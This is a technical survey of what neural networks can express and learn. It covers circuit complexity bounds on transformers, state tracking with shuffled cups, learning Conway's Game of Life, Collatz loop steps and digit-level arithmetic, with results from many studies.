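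Circuits in the class TC⁰ have constant depth, regardless of input length, but they can use stronger gates called threshold gates, which take any number of inputs and output 1 if at least k of them are 1. *M²RNN* (2026) points out that parity is in TC⁰. This is because threshold gates can compute parity by counting, as the hand-built network does. Circuits of two-input gates can also count n bits, but they need logarithmic depth. They can therefore replace threshold gates, so every problem in TC⁰ is also in NC¹.

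Transformers of fixed depth fall in TC⁰ because threshold gates can do all the arithmetic of a layer in constant depth. Attention multiplies numbers, takes exponentials, adds up n weighted terms and divides by the total weight. Adding n numbers is mostly counting, and the other operations also have constant-depth threshold circuits, as long as the numbers are short. *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025) credits the result to Merrill and Sabharwal. Their analysis allows each number a constant multiple of log n bits, which is enough to store a position in the text. A 50-layer transformer then corresponds to a circuit 50 times as deep as the circuit for one layer, and this depth does not grow with n.

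### Why five cups are as hard as anything in NC¹

David Barrington proved in 1989 that the problem of shuffling five objects is complete for NC¹. This means that the problem belongs to the class and that a very simple, constant-depth translation can turn any other problem in the class into a list of shuffles.

The translation represents true and false as shuffles. False means leaving the cups alone, and true means rotating three of them. Let P move the cup in place 1 to place 2, the one in 2 to 3, and the one in 3 to 1. Let Q do the same with places 3, 4 and 5. Now carry out P, Q, the reverse of P and the reverse of Q:

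ABCDE → CABDE → CAEBD → AECBD → AEBDC.

The result again rotates three cups, this time those in places 2, 3 and 5. Suppose we apply P and its reverse only if a is true, and Q and its reverse only if b is true. If a is false, only Q and its reverse remain, and they cancel. If b is false, P and its reverse cancel. The cups therefore move only if both a and b are true, so the four steps compute AND.

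Adding the reverse of the rotation at the end gives NOT, because true then becomes "no change" and false becomes a rotation. AND and NOT are enough to build any circuit. Each layer of AND gates makes the list about four times as long, so a circuit of depth d becomes a list of roughly 4^d shuffles. If d is c·log₂ n, the list's length is roughly n^(2c), which is polynomial in n.

The construction fails with four cups. Any two rotations of three cups then share at least two places, and the four steps produce at most a pair of simultaneous swaps, such as (1 2) and (3 4). Two such pairs give the same result in either order, so everything cancels at the next gate. A system is solvable if this cancellation always happens after a fixed number of levels. *Structured Sparse Transition Matrices to Enable State Tracking in State-Space Models* (2025) cites a 1992 theorem that puts every solvable group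 of shuffles in TC⁰.

If constant-depth threshold circuits could follow five cups through lists of every length, Barrington's translation would let them solve every problem in NC¹. Most researchers believe they cannot. The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) makes clear that the claim that no fixed-depth transformer with numbers of logarithmic length can track five cups at every length depends on this belief.

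### Whether TC⁰ and NC¹ differ

The question was still open in November 2026, when *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) again assumed that the classes differ. That month, Anthropic published a computer-checked proof of a related result, VP ≠ VNP, which is an algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP about circuits that add and multiply. Lance Fortnow explained in Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) that the proof provides no technique for separating the traditional classes.

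The second result is a lower bound for ordinary circuits. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem* reports that Or Zamir and Ryan Williams found it in OpenAI's long paper on matrix multiplication. By their analysis, checking whether a list of length n contains a duplicate takes at least n(log n)^a gates for some positive a. The previous record for problems in NP was a linear bound. The new bound cannot separate TC⁰ from NC¹, because a constant-depth circuit can find duplicates by comparing all pairs at once.

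No conjecture is needed if the numbers inside the transformer have a fixed number of bits, regardless of input length. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* reviews proofs that the only variables such a transformer can handle at every length are those that never change once set. Under other rounding rules, it can also handle some variables that change, but never five-cup shuffles. Real models have a fixed number of bits, but they also have a maximum input length, so neither limit determines the length at which a particular model must fail.

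### What transformers learn

Liu and colleagues also tested whether training finds the shortcuts. They trained shallow transformers on shuffles of four and five objects, movements around a ring, nested brackets and several other systems, and gradient descent did find low-depth solutions. However, the loss compared the model's answer with the correct state after every instruction, not just at the end, which gave the model the kind of detailed feedback that made parity easy.

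*(How) Do Language Models Track State?* (2025) found that some trained language models combine instructions in a hierarchy, much like the tree above. Others first work out whether the total shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. Counting is enough to determine this in a constant number of layers, and the result narrows the 120 possible arrangements of five cups to 60. These models then combine instructions in a hierarchy to identify the right one.

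The evidence comes from running a model on a wrong input, replacing some of its internal values with those from a run on the right input, and checking whether the correct answer returns. If the model computes evenness separately, some replacements should restore half of the accuracy on average and others should restore all of it. The researchers knew of no earlier proposal for this second method, a partial shortcut that the model learned in training.

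### Looped layers and chain of thought

A looped transformer can apply its layers a variable number of times. With a number of repetitions proportional to log n, it can express a function that follows five cups through n swaps, which a fixed-depth transformer probably cannot. If the number of repetitions is fixed in advance, the model is just a deeper fixed-depth transformer, a point that *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* makes about tracking a state indefinitely.

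A model can also track the state with chain of thought, by writing out the state after each instruction. For the list at the start of this section, it would write BACDE, BCADE, DCABE and DCEBA. Each row depends only on the previous row and one instruction, so a fixed number of layers is enough to produce it, but the chain is as long as the list. *A Little Depth Goes a Long Way* shows that repeating the layers a logarithmic number of times is enough, while a chain with only logarithmically many steps is not. A repetition updates every position at once, whereas each step of a chain adds a single piece of text.

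These results describe what the best possible weights can do, and trained models can fall far short of that. *The Lagrangian Brain* (2026) trained several transformers on five-object shuffles and counted only exact answers as correct. At 40 instructions, a length within the training range, transformers with two and six layers got at most 14.4% right, as did a looped transformer that ran its layers once for every eight instructions. Running the looped layers once per instruction raised accuracy to 68.2%, but none of the transformers solved any example with 100 or more instructions.

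Too few layers cannot fully explain the failures. According to *T²MLR* (2026), the shallowest solution that transformers are known to learn uses ⌈log₂ n⌉ layers for n instructions. For 40 instructions that is six layers, which the larger fixed-depth model had. The looped transformer that ran once per instruction also had enough iterations for the simple loop, but it had learned an approximate step, whose errors accumulate.

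*The Lagrangian Brain* contrasts this with a method that stores the step as a table. The method records which combinations of state, instruction and next state occur in the training data, forbids all others, and applies the table from left to right. If the training data include every combination, the method is exact on sequences of any length. Five cups with all 120 possible shuffles as instructions have 14,400 combinations, so the data can realistically cover them all, but complete coverage would be hopeless for a memory of 100 bits.

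### Recurrent networks that can and cannot swap

A recurrent network reads one instruction at a time and updates a stored state, as the program does. But state-space models, the most common modern kind, cannot do the task at every length, assuming again that the two circuit classes differ. They update their state linearly, and in the simplest versions each new input only rescales each stored number separately and adds something to it. Rescaling by 2 and then by 3 is the same as rescaling by 3 and then by 2, whereas the result of a series of swaps depends on their order. *The Illusion of State in State-Space Models* proves that such models stay within TC⁰, like transformers, despite having a recurrent state.

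Linear updates can track the cups if they mix the stored numbers. Gated DeltaNet, a recurrent layer that several recent language models use, multiplies its state by

I − βkkᵀ,

where I leaves the state as it is, k is a direction of length 1 and β is a number that the network chooses at each step. (The full update also includes a forgetting factor and a term for writing new values.) The multiplication shrinks or reverses the part of the state that lies along k and leaves the rest alone. To swap the first two places, let k be (1, −1, 0, 0, 0)/√2, which picks out the difference between them. If they hold 10 and 20, then β = 2 reverses the difference and gives 20 and 10. With β = 1, the difference disappears and both places hold 15, so the network has lost track of which cup was which.

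Early versions restricted β to values between 0 and 1. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* cites a proof that, with β up to 2 and numbers of fixed precision, a Gated DeltaNet can simulate every finite-state machine. For β up to 1, the paper itself proves that the network can handle every system without repeating cycles and a few with them, including one that decides whether a string has even length. Earlier work had shown that this is impossible in exact arithmetic, but the new construction works because the network rounds its numbers.

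*M²RNN* instead makes the recurrence nonlinear, which also gives the model more expressive power than ordinary transformers and simple state-space models. But *T²MLR* points out that a fixed-size state must compress everything the model may later need to look up, while attention can return to the original text. *T²MLR* therefore adds recurrence to a transformer and tests it on a task that alternates between tracking shuffles of five objects and retrieving stored items.

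### Measurements on longer sequences

*A Fine-Grained Hierarchy* compares the architectures on StateBench, a set of artificial tasks with four kinds of variable update. Each model had 275 million parameters and trained on sequences of 8 to 256 updates. The test sequences had up to 64,000 updates.

| Kind of update | Transformer | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 1 | Gated DeltaNet, β up to 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
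| Set once (`let x = 4`) | fails on longer sequences | perfect | perfect |
| Overwrite (`x = 4`) | fails on longer sequences | perfect | perfect |
| Increment (`x = x + 5`) | fails on longer sequences | perfect | perfect |
| Swap two variables | not fully learned even up to 256 | perfect up to 256, then declines | perfect up to 256, declines beyond about 2,500 |

How soon the transformers failed depended on how they represented positions. Those with rotary position embeddings, a common way of encoding the distance between words, maintained their performance up to roughly ten times the training length, while those without any position encoding got worse as soon as sequences exceeded the training length.

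Expressive power explains part of this table. It explains why allowing β = 2 helps with swaps, but not why the resulting network eventually fails on them, since suitable weights exist for every length. Theory also did not predict the perfect scores on increments with β up to 1. Swaps and increments are both highly sensitive in Hahn and Rofin's sense, since changing an early update often changes the final answer. Presenting the swap sequences in order of increasing sensitivity barely affected most of the models.

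Language models trained on ordinary text did worse. Two 7-billion-parameter versions of Olmo 3, one a hybrid with Gated DeltaNet layers and β up to 2, reached about 90% on overwriting but performed at chance on swaps at every length, even though the test offered only five possible answers. The same sequence was also much harder when it described named spreadsheet cells than when it used a format familiar from other tests of long inputs.

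The benchmark also covers Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two versions of GPT-6, which had to write out the final state themselves. They did well on variables that are set once or overwritten. Their accuracy on increments and swaps fell with length and dropped to chance between 10,000 and 64,000 tokens (the words and word fragments a model reads). A tree for 64,000 updates has only 16 levels, and large language models typically have dozens of layers. The circuit classes describe what happens as the length grows without limit, so they do not by themselves explain a failure at this length.

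## Predicting several steps of Conway's Game of Life

The Game of Life, which the mathematician John Conway devised in 1970, repeats one simple step, like the cup shuffles, but its board has far too many states for a network to combine the steps in a tree: 32 by 32 cells already have 2¹⁰²⁴. Each cell is alive or dead, and all cells change at the same moment:

- A live cell stays alive if two or three of the eight cells around it are alive.
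- A dead cell comes alive if exactly three of them are alive.
- Every other cell is dead at the next step.

For example, three live cells in a horizontal row turn into a vertical row. The middle cell has two live neighbours and survives, while the cells at the ends have one each and die. The cells directly above and below the middle have three each and come alive.

The task is to predict the board n steps later, which a program can do by applying the rule n times. Suitable patterns can carry out any computation, so a general shortcut for predicting many steps would be a shortcut for every program, and few researchers expect one. But most experiments with small networks involve only one to five steps, so the depth of the computation is not what makes the task hard for them.

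### A network that computes the rule exactly

Let c be 1 for a live cell and 0 for a dead one, let N be the number of its live neighbours, and let s = 2N + c. A live cell with two neighbours has s = 5, a dead cell with three has s = 6, and a live cell with three has s = 7. These are the only cells that are alive at the next step. Three ReLU units can therefore compute the rule:

a = ReLU(5 − s)
b = ReLU(s − 7)
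next state = ReLU(1 − a − b).

Unit a is positive when s is too low, and unit b is positive when s is too high. If both are 0, the cell is alive. Otherwise at least one is 1 or more, and the result is 0.

In a convolutional network, a and b are filters that look at a 3 by 3 patch of the board. Each has nine weights and a constant, which makes 20 parameters. The unit that combines them adds two weights and a constant, for a total of 23. Predicting n steps takes n copies of these two layers, plus a final layer with two parameters that turns the result into a probability. The network has 2n + 1 layers and 23n + 2 parameters, or 11 layers and 117 parameters for five steps. A looped version needs only one step's parameters for any n.

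Unrolling therefore takes few resources when n is small. The network also avoids the problem that plain networks had with copying because it uses the same weights at every position on the board.

### Minimal networks rarely learn even one step

In 2020, Jacob Springer and Garrett Kenyon tested whether training finds such solutions. They trained 64 networks per setting, each on a million examples. Only three of the 64 minimal one-step networks learned the rule, and no minimal network learned to predict two or more steps.

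Wider networks did better. Ahmed and Davis (2026) report in *It's Much Easier for Neural Networks to Learn Game of Life Dynamics* that more than half of the one-step networks succeeded once they had three times the minimal number of filters. Bibin and Dereventsov (2024) report in *Data-Centric Approach to Constrained Machine Learning* that networks needed about five to ten times the minimum to succeed at one or two steps. Predicting three to five steps required still wider networks, with irregular results.

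Small changes to the weights could also prevent learning. Springer and Kenyon took networks that had learned the rule, flipped the signs of one to eight of their starting or trained weights, and trained the networks again. In both cases, a single flip could make a network fail, and more flips did more damage.

The density of live cells in the training boards also affected success, which was most likely when about 38% of the cells were alive. At that density, about 37% of cells are alive one step later. This is close to the highest share the rule can produce from random boards, so the training data includes many examples of both live and dead outcomes.

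Sufficiently wide networks easily learn to predict one step. In *Cellular automata as convolutional neural networks*, Gilpin (2018) used networks with 12 hidden layers of 100 units, or more than 110,000 weights. They learned the Game of Life and every randomly chosen rule that Gilpin tried. In narrower networks, the loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped suddenly when the network learned another part of the rule, and some runs never learned all of it. Transformers can also learn one step. *The Geometry of Logic* (2026) reports that *LifeGPT* predicted 109 of 110 unseen boards perfectly.

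### What a loop adds

Bibin and Dereventsov compared a loop with its unrolled version. Their tied network applied the same 23 weights n times, once per step, while the untied network had a separate set of 23 weights for each step. They trained both on pairs of boards n steps apart, using ten training algorithms and 100 runs for each combination. They counted a run as a success only if the network predicted every cell of 100 large test boards correctly.

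Half of the experiments used random boards. The other half used a single board that Bibin and Dereventsov designed by hand, with mirror symmetry and a selection of informative patterns. They also tried both ReLU and tanh (an S-shaped curve that levels off at −1 and 1) as the function for the first layer. The success rates with the training algorithm Adam were as follows.

| Task and network | Tanh, random boards | Tanh, designed board | ReLU, random boards | ReLU, designed board |
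|---|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 89% | 96% | 24% | 25% |
| Two steps, tied | 44% | 81% | 8% | 25% |
| Two steps, untied | 15% | 68% | 2% | 2% |

Tying the weights helped with most but not all of the algorithms. With three or more steps, neither network succeeded in any run, regardless of the starting weights, algorithm or learning rate.

With tanh on random boards, the tied network's success rate was 44% for two steps and 89% for one, even though the same 23 weights solve both tasks. The loop accounts for the improvement from 15% to 44% on two steps, but since the tied network already has the loop, something else makes the second step hard.

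A likely cause, as with parity, is the lack of feedback on the intermediate result. The network has to apply a rule it has only partly learned to a board it has already got partly wrong, and the final error does not show which application of the rule went wrong. The designed board nearly doubled the tied network's success rate, so better data can partly compensate for the missing feedback.

### Many steps with intermediate boards or short examples

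Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, trained a convolutional network to predict the next board and then fed each prediction back in as input. The network had 116,000 weights and no loop inside a single pass, and it predicted eight steps of the Game of Life on 8 by 8 boards with no wrong cells. A diffusion model, which starts from noise and refines all eight future boards together, got the whole sequence right only 25% of the time.

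How a network represents positions also affects whether it learns the step. One of Guo and Liu's transformers read the board as a single line of cells and completed 39% of the eight-step sequences. Nearly all its errors were in cells at the edge, which have neighbours on the opposite side of the board. Giving the transformer row and column positions instead raised the completion rate to 100% without adding any weights.

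A looped network can also learn many steps without being trained on the boards in between. *LSTM-UT* (Kavuncu and Hafez, 2026) tested this on Rule 30, a chaotic relative of the Game of Life on a single row of cells. A cell's new value is the XOR of its left neighbour with the OR of itself and its right neighbour. The looped transformers applied their layers once per step and were trained on 1 to 12 steps, with only the last row as the target. The plain version learned this but lost accuracy somewhere between 18 and 31 steps. Another version multiplied the state carried from one repetition to the next by 0.9, so that small errors faded, and got 99.6% of rows exactly right after 60 steps.

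The Rule 30 networks probably succeeded where the tied Life network failed partly because their training examples included single steps. These teach the rule directly, and the loop could then reuse it on longer examples. Bibin and Dereventsov's two-step networks were trained only on boards two steps apart. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training examples, because the Rule 30 networks also had about 50,000 weights instead of 23, and the rule was different.

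Larger looped models do not always succeed. *What Limits Recursive Reasoning Models* (Shakhvalieva, Kharchev and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could predict a Life board k steps ahead, given the board and k. A transformer without a loop was right 8% of the time. Two looped designs scored 5% and 7%, a third scored 55%, and the researchers' own scored 66%. None of these models matched the number of repetitions to k, so they had to learn when to stop changing the board as well as how to change it.

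Training details had a large effect. Computing each update from one batch of 8,192 examples gave 63% accuracy on the harder test sets, while splitting the same number into four smaller batches and summing the gradients gave 38%. Running the loop longer at test time helped little.

*Beyond Memorization* (2025) studied one-dimensional automata whose rule the model first had to infer from a series of rows. A four-layer transformer predicted the next row correctly 95% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 40% for two steps ahead and below 25% for three. Letting the model repeat its layers a variable number of times extended its predictions by roughly one step. Training it to write out the intermediate rows made its predictions nearly perfect up to four steps ahead.

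### A rule that switches on and off again

Minimal networks fail even at predicting one step, which the difficulty of multi-step prediction does not explain. Ahmed and Davis suspected that the cause was the activation function, the nonlinear function that each unit applies to its weighted sum. As the number of live neighbours grows, a cell's next state goes from dead to alive and back to dead. ReLU is monotonic, so its output never falls as its input rises. A single ReLU unit can therefore detect too few neighbours or too many, but not both, and training has to coordinate two units.

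With a quadratic function, one filter is enough, because a quadratic both rises and falls. For instance, 2.5 − (s − 6)² is positive when s is 5, 6 or 7 and negative for every other whole number.

Ahmed and Davis trained minimal one-step networks with ten activation functions, some of which had learnable parameters. One was a quadratic with learnable coefficients. Another was PReLU, which works like ReLU for positive inputs but multiplies negative inputs by a learnable slope. If that slope becomes negative, PReLU is no longer monotonic.

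| Activation function | Successful runs | Monotonic? |
|---|---|---|
| Learnable quadratic | 128 of 128 | can change in training |
| PReLU | 124 of 128 | can change in training |
| Square, x² | 15 of 16 | no |
| SiLU, a smooth curve similar to ReLU | 15 of 16 | no |
| Absolute value | 8 of 16 | no |
| Leaky ReLU, with a small fixed slope for negative inputs | 4 of 16 | yes |
| CELU, a smoothed variant of ReLU | 1 of 16 | yes |
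| ReLU, tanh and sigmoid | 0 of 16 each | yes |

PReLU succeeded in all 128 runs even when Ahmed and Davis froze the weights after the first layer and trained only the 3 by 3 filters and the slopes. The result for ReLU is consistent with Springer and Kenyon's 4.7% success rate, because at that rate 16 runs would all fail almost half of the time.

The results broadly fit the explanation, but monotonicity cannot be the only cause. When Ahmed and Davis fixed PReLU's slope at 0.25, which makes it monotonic, networks still succeeded in 59% of 128 runs. Tanh is also monotonic, and networks using it failed in all 16 of Ahmed and Davis's runs but succeeded in 89% of Bibin and Dereventsov's runs with Adam. The two studies arranged the layers differently and used different losses, learning rates and densities of live cells. With the absolute value, a network can compute the rule using a single filter,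 since |s − 6| is at most 1 exactly when the cell should be alive, but networks using it succeeded only half of the time.

ReLU units can also get stuck, because a unit that is off on every example receives no gradient. A slope for negative inputs prevents this. In the minimal network, all information passes through the single unit that combines a and b. Since a and b are never negative, this unit stays off for every board if its two weights and its constant all start out negative. With random signs, that happens in one run out of eight. More runs may get stuck later in training.

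### Lottery tickets

Springer and Kenyon explained their results with the lottery-ticket hypothesis. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2018) showed that a large trained network often contains a much smaller one that can learn the task alone if it starts with the initial weights it had in the large network. On this view, a wide network succeeds because it contains many small networks, at least one of which is likely to have lucky starting weights, while a minimal network has only one chance at them.

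A rough calculation supports this for one step. A network with twice the minimal width has four filters and two units that combine them. A minimal network uses two filters and one combining unit, so the wider network contains 12 possible minimal networks. If each independently had a 4.7% chance of success, at least one would succeed in 44% of runs. With three times the minimal width, there are 45 such networks and the figure is 88%. The observed success rates were at most 31% at double width in Ahmed and Davis's tests and more than half at triple width in Springer and Kenyon's. Perfect agreement would be surprising because the small networks share filters and train together.

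Later work suggests that a lucky initialization is largely one in which the weights have the right signs. In *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*, Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024) analysed a single-neuron network, a·ReLU(wx), that has to learn ReLU(x). It succeeds only if a and w both start out positive, which is one of the four possible sign combinations. If w starts out negative, for example, the neuron outputs zero for every positive x, so it gets no gradient from the only inputs for which the target is nonzero.

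Gadhikar, Jacobs and colleagues (2025), in *Sign-In to the Lottery*, retrained an image classifier after pruning 90% of its weights. When they started the remaining weights with their trained signs but random sizes, the classifier regained its full accuracy of about 75%. When they kept the trained sizes and randomised the signs, it reached 71%, no better than from a completely random start. This agrees with the finding that flipping a single sign damaged the Life networks.

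However, extra width can help a network escape from a bad start, as well as improve its chance of a good one. Gadhikar and Burkholz showed that additional inputs can let training correct a wrong sign in w, because the unit is then on for some examples with positive x. The additional inputs do not help if a has the wrong sign. *The Effects of Mild Over-parameterization on the Optimization Landscape* (2020) describes experiments in which one network learned to imitate another. When both had the same number of units, gradient descent tended to get stuck in local minima. Adding one unit to the learning network made this much rarer, and with two extra units it did not happen in any of the cases tested.

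Ahmed and Davis's explanation is compatible with the lottery-ticket hypothesis, although they present it as an alternative. A network needs two ReLU filters to compute the rule but only one quadratic filter, so the minimal ReLU network has a spare filter when its units are made quadratic. The share of starting weights that lead to a solution therefore depends on the activation function as well as the width. The lottery-ticket hypothesis describes why extra width helps a ReLU network, but it does not explain why so few of that network's subnetworks have starting weights that lead to a solution. Ahmed and Davis tested only one step, so it is unclear whether better activation functions would also help a minimal looped network learn three steps.

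## Arithmetic with loops: the Collatz step and long multiplication

In most of the Game of Life experiments, every board in a task needed the same number of steps. Many programs instead examine their data to decide how long to loop. The following one takes an odd number n:

```
while n is odd:  n = (3*n + 1) / 2
while n is even: n = n / 2
return n
```

Starting from 7, the first loop gives 11, 17 and 26, and the second loop halves 26 to give 13. Starting from 27, the first loop gives 41 and 62, and the second gives 31. Charton and Narayanan (2025), in *Transformers know more than they can tell*, call one pass through both loops a long Collatz step, after Lothar Collatz, who proposed in 1937 that repeating these operations always leads to 1.

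### How long each loop runs

Each pass of the first loop multiplies n + 1 by 3/2, because (3n + 1)/2 + 1 = 3(n + 1)/2. For n = 7, the values of n + 1 are 8, 12, 18 and 27. Each pass removes one factor of 2 from n + 1, and the loop stops when none is left. The number of passes is therefore the number of factors of 2 in the initial n + 1, which equals the number of ones at the end of n in binary. For example, n = 7 (111 in binary) needs three passes, and n = 27 (11011) needs two.

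Let k be the number of passes and h the number of halvings that follow. The result is then

((3/2)^k · (n + 1) − 1) / 2^h.

A network that has computed k and h can therefore use this formula instead of running the loops.

The last k + h + 1 binary digits of n determine both lengths. Numbers ending in 001 have k = 1 and h = 1, those ending in 1101 have k = 1 and h = 2, and those ending in 1011, such as 27, have k = 2 and h = 1. A random odd number has a given pair of lengths with probability 1/2^(k+h), so a quarter of all odd numbers have the shortest loops. Long loops are rare, but 2³⁹ − 1, about 550 billion, takes 39 passes of the first loop.

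### Accuracy in 56 number bases

Charton and Narayanan trained a separate transformer for each number base from 2 to 57. Each one trained on about 300 million random odd numbers below 10¹², paired with their results and written as digits in that base. The test used 100,000 random numbers, almost none of which had appeared in training.

Accuracy ranged from 25% in base 3 to 99.7% in bases 16, 24 and 32. It was at least 88% in all but one of the even bases and below 72% in 23 of the 28 odd bases.

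Accuracy rose in jumps, and the levels between the jumps were the same in every base. At each jump, a network went from getting almost no numbers with a particular pair of loop lengths right to getting nearly all of them right.

| Expected accuracy | Loop lengths (k, h) that the network handles | Odd bases that ended at this level |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | (1, 1) | 3 |
| 37.5% | also (2, 1) | 11 |
| 56.25% | also (1, 2) and (3, 1) | 5, 13, 19, 29, 35, 37, 53, 55 |
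| 71.9% | also (1, 3), (2, 2) and (4, 1) | 7, 21, 23, 25, 27, 31, 39, 41, 47, 49, 51 |

The base-11 network, for example, could handle numbers with the same loop lengths as 27 but not those with the same lengths as 7.

The base matters because it affects how easily a network can read the binary ending. A digit in base 32 stands for five binary digits, so the last two digits determine both loop lengths for 98% of inputs. In base 3, every digit can change the binary ending, as with parity. To tell whether n ends in 01 or 11, one has to add and subtract its base-3 digits alternately, starting from the right, and take the remainder after division by 4. For 7, which is 21 in base 3, this gives 1 − 2 = −1, which leaves a remainder of 3, so the binary ending is 11.

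Charton and Narayanan suspected that the networks first converted their input to binary, so they trained other networks only to convert between bases. Just eight of these 108 networks reached 98% accuracy, all on closely related bases such as 4 and 8, and most of the rest scored below 0.2%. Researchers still don't know how the odd-base networks recognise binary endings.

### Correct arithmetic with the wrong loop length

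The wrong answers follow a pattern too. In a typical odd base, about 70% of them were exactly 2, 4 or 8 times the correct result, as if the network had stopped halving too early. After one pass of the first loop, the base-27 network halves at most three times. The number 21 goes to 32, which takes five halvings to reach 1, so by this pattern the network would answer 4.

If the first loop is too long for the network, it usually makes as many passes as it has learned and then halves once. The base-19 network had learned up to three passes. The number 31 needs five, which give 242, and halving that gives 121. Three passes give 107, so the network's answer would be about half of 107. Charton and Narayanan found that in more than 90% of all failures, the network did the right calculation with the wrong loop lengths.

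They conclude that the hard part is the control flow, deciding how many times to run each loop, not the arithmetic. The jumps in accuracy support this. When a network begins to recognise a new pair of lengths, it gets the corresponding arithmetic right almost at once, so it doesn't seem to learn a separate calculation for each pair. Accuracy still rose in the same kind of jumps when the task had no halvings. But all the evidence comes from the networks' answers, so it doesn't show how the weights store the calculation.

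The best networks fit the conclusion less well. In base 24, 93% of the wrong answers were within 3% of the correct one, whereas a wrong loop length would normally change the result by much more. In one example, the network got only two of ten digits wrong, both in the middle. These look like arithmetic errors on inputs with long loops.

A network can score 99.7% without having learned the loops in general. Longer loops are so rare that a network that handled every input with k + h up to 12 and no others would reach that accuracy. The base-32 network failed on every test number that needed more than nine passes of the first loop, and the base-24 network failed on every one that needed more than ten, whereas the program handles all of these numbers.

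Loop lengths can be harder to learn alone than as part of the full calculation. In another experiment, Charton and Narayanan trained networks to output only the loop lengths, k and h. In bases 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32 the networks were always right, but in odd bases they answered "1 and 1" every time and stayed at 25% accuracy. The base-30 network reached 56%, compared with 89% when it had to compute the whole result. Charton and Narayanan suggest that networks get stuck on "1 and 1" because at least one of the two numbers is right three quarters of the time. The full result has no equally easy answer that is partly right, so the added arithmetic seems to help networks learn the loop lengths.

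Making long loops more common in the training data did not solve the problem either. When first loops of 1 to 16 passes were equally common, accuracy reached 100% in bases 24 and 48 but fell to about 1% or less in the odd bases. The many easy examples in the original data seem to be necessary for these networks to start learning.

In these transformers, a four-layer encoder reads the input once, and then a one-layer decoder writes the answer digit by digit, reading back what it has written. In base 24, the decoder usually runs about nine times per answer. The repeated runs can help with the arithmetic, but the network never writes intermediate values such as 11 and 17. It also starts with the leading digit, which depends on both loop lengths, so it must effectively determine both lengths before it writes anything.

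### Carrying in addition

School addition has a loop of known length, with one pass per column, and the only information carried from one pass to the next is whether to add a 1. This loop also has a shortcut. Two digits that add up to 8 or less never produce a carry, and two that add up to 10 or more always do. If they add up to 9, the column passes on the carry it receives. The carry into a column therefore depends only on the nearest column to its right whose digits do not add up to 9.

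A digit of a sum can depend on a column far to its right. For instance, 34,996 + 25,007 = 60,003, but 34,996 + 25,003 = 59,999, so changing the last digit of one number changes the first digit of the sum. Language models normally write that first digit before they have worked through the other columns. Such long-range dependence is rare in random numbers, because the digits in every column in between must add up to 9, and only one pair of digits in ten does.

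Bie, Dick and colleagues (2026), in *AI-rithmetic*, tested seven language-model systems, including GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced. They asked the models to add two numbers of up to 100 digits each and write only the answer. Accuracy fell as the numbers got longer, and most models made a noticeable number of errors at 20 digits.

Two kinds of mistake accounted for 88% of Claude Opus 4.1's errors, 63% of GPT-5's and 92% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. One was a wrong carry in a close case, where a column's total was exactly 9 or 10. For some models, the errors looked independent of one another. If each close case goes wrong with probability p, a sum with n of them is correct with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. A sum of 75-digit numbers has about 15 close cases, so a p of just 2% would make about a quarter of such sums wrong.

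The other mistake was misalignment, or adding digits from different columns. GPT-5 reads digits in groups of three from the left, and it did better when the length of the numbers was a multiple of three, so that no shorter group was left over. This difficulty comes from how the model receives the numbers and has little to do with the loop. Researchers have tried better encodings of position as one remedy.

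### What each digit of a product depends on

Long multiplication adds an inner loop. Number the digits of both factors from the right, starting at 0. The product aᵢ·bⱼ then belongs to column i + j, and for two four-digit numbers the program is:

```
carry = 0
for k in 0..7:
    total = carry + sum of a[i]*b[j] over all i + j = k
    c[k]  = total mod 10
    carry = total div 10
```

In 47 × 86, column 0 contains 7 × 6 = 42, so the program writes 2 and carries 4. Column 1 contains 4 × 6 + 7 × 8 = 80, which becomes 84 with the carry, so it writes 4 and carries 8. Column 2 contains 4 × 8 = 32, which becomes 40 with the carry, so the result is 4,042. The carry can now exceed 1, and with four-digit factors it can reach 30 or more.

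| Digit of the answer | Products in its own column | Products that can affect it |
|---|---|---|
| c₀ (ones) | 1 | 1 |
| c₁ | 2 | 3 |
| c₂ | 3 | 6 |
| c₃ | 4 | 10 |
| c₄ | 3 | 13 |
| c₅ | 2 | 15 |
| c₆ | 1 | 16 |
| c₇ (leading digit) | 0 | 16 |

In long multiplication, the first and last digits of the answer are the easiest. The last digit needs only one product, and the first can usually be estimated from the leading digits of the factors. A middle digit can't be estimated this way because it is the last digit of a large sum. Leaving out one product from that sum usually makes the digit wrong, so adding up most of the products correctly does little to improve a network's accuracy, much as with parity.

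### Removing the intermediate steps during training

Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025), in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, trained small transformers on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers, written with the ones digit first. A network given ordinary training, in which it sees only the two factors and the answer, got about 1% of the products right, although it got 81% of the individual digits right. Of the product's eight digits, numbered from the ones digit c₀ to c₇, the network learned c₀, c₁ and c₇ almost immediately and c₂ somewhat later, but it never learned c₃ to c₆. Increasing the network from two layers to twelve made no difference.

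The same two-layer network reached 100% accuracy when its training text initially included the working. For 12 × 34, the working contains the partial products 48 and 360 and their running sum, 408. After each pass through the training data, Bai and colleagues deleted eight more symbols from the start of the working, until only the question and answer remained. By then, the network could do the calculation without writing it out.

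This method is called implicit chain of thought. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) used an earlier form, which trained an extra network to imitate the internal states of a model that writes out its steps. The aim was to avoid long outputs, since a five-digit multiplication needed about seventy intermediate symbols. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (2024) instead deleted the steps gradually, which is simpler.

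The successful network has the same architecture as the one that failed, and neither outputs intermediate steps at test time. A two-layer transformer can therefore express four-digit multiplication, but ordinary training failed to find suitable weights.

### How the trained network multiplies

Bai and colleagues examined the successful network's attention patterns. Each layer has four attention heads, which are separate attention operations that run in parallel. In the first layer, a head typically attends to one digit of each factor, and the network stores information about their product at the current position. The second layer collects the products needed from these positions.

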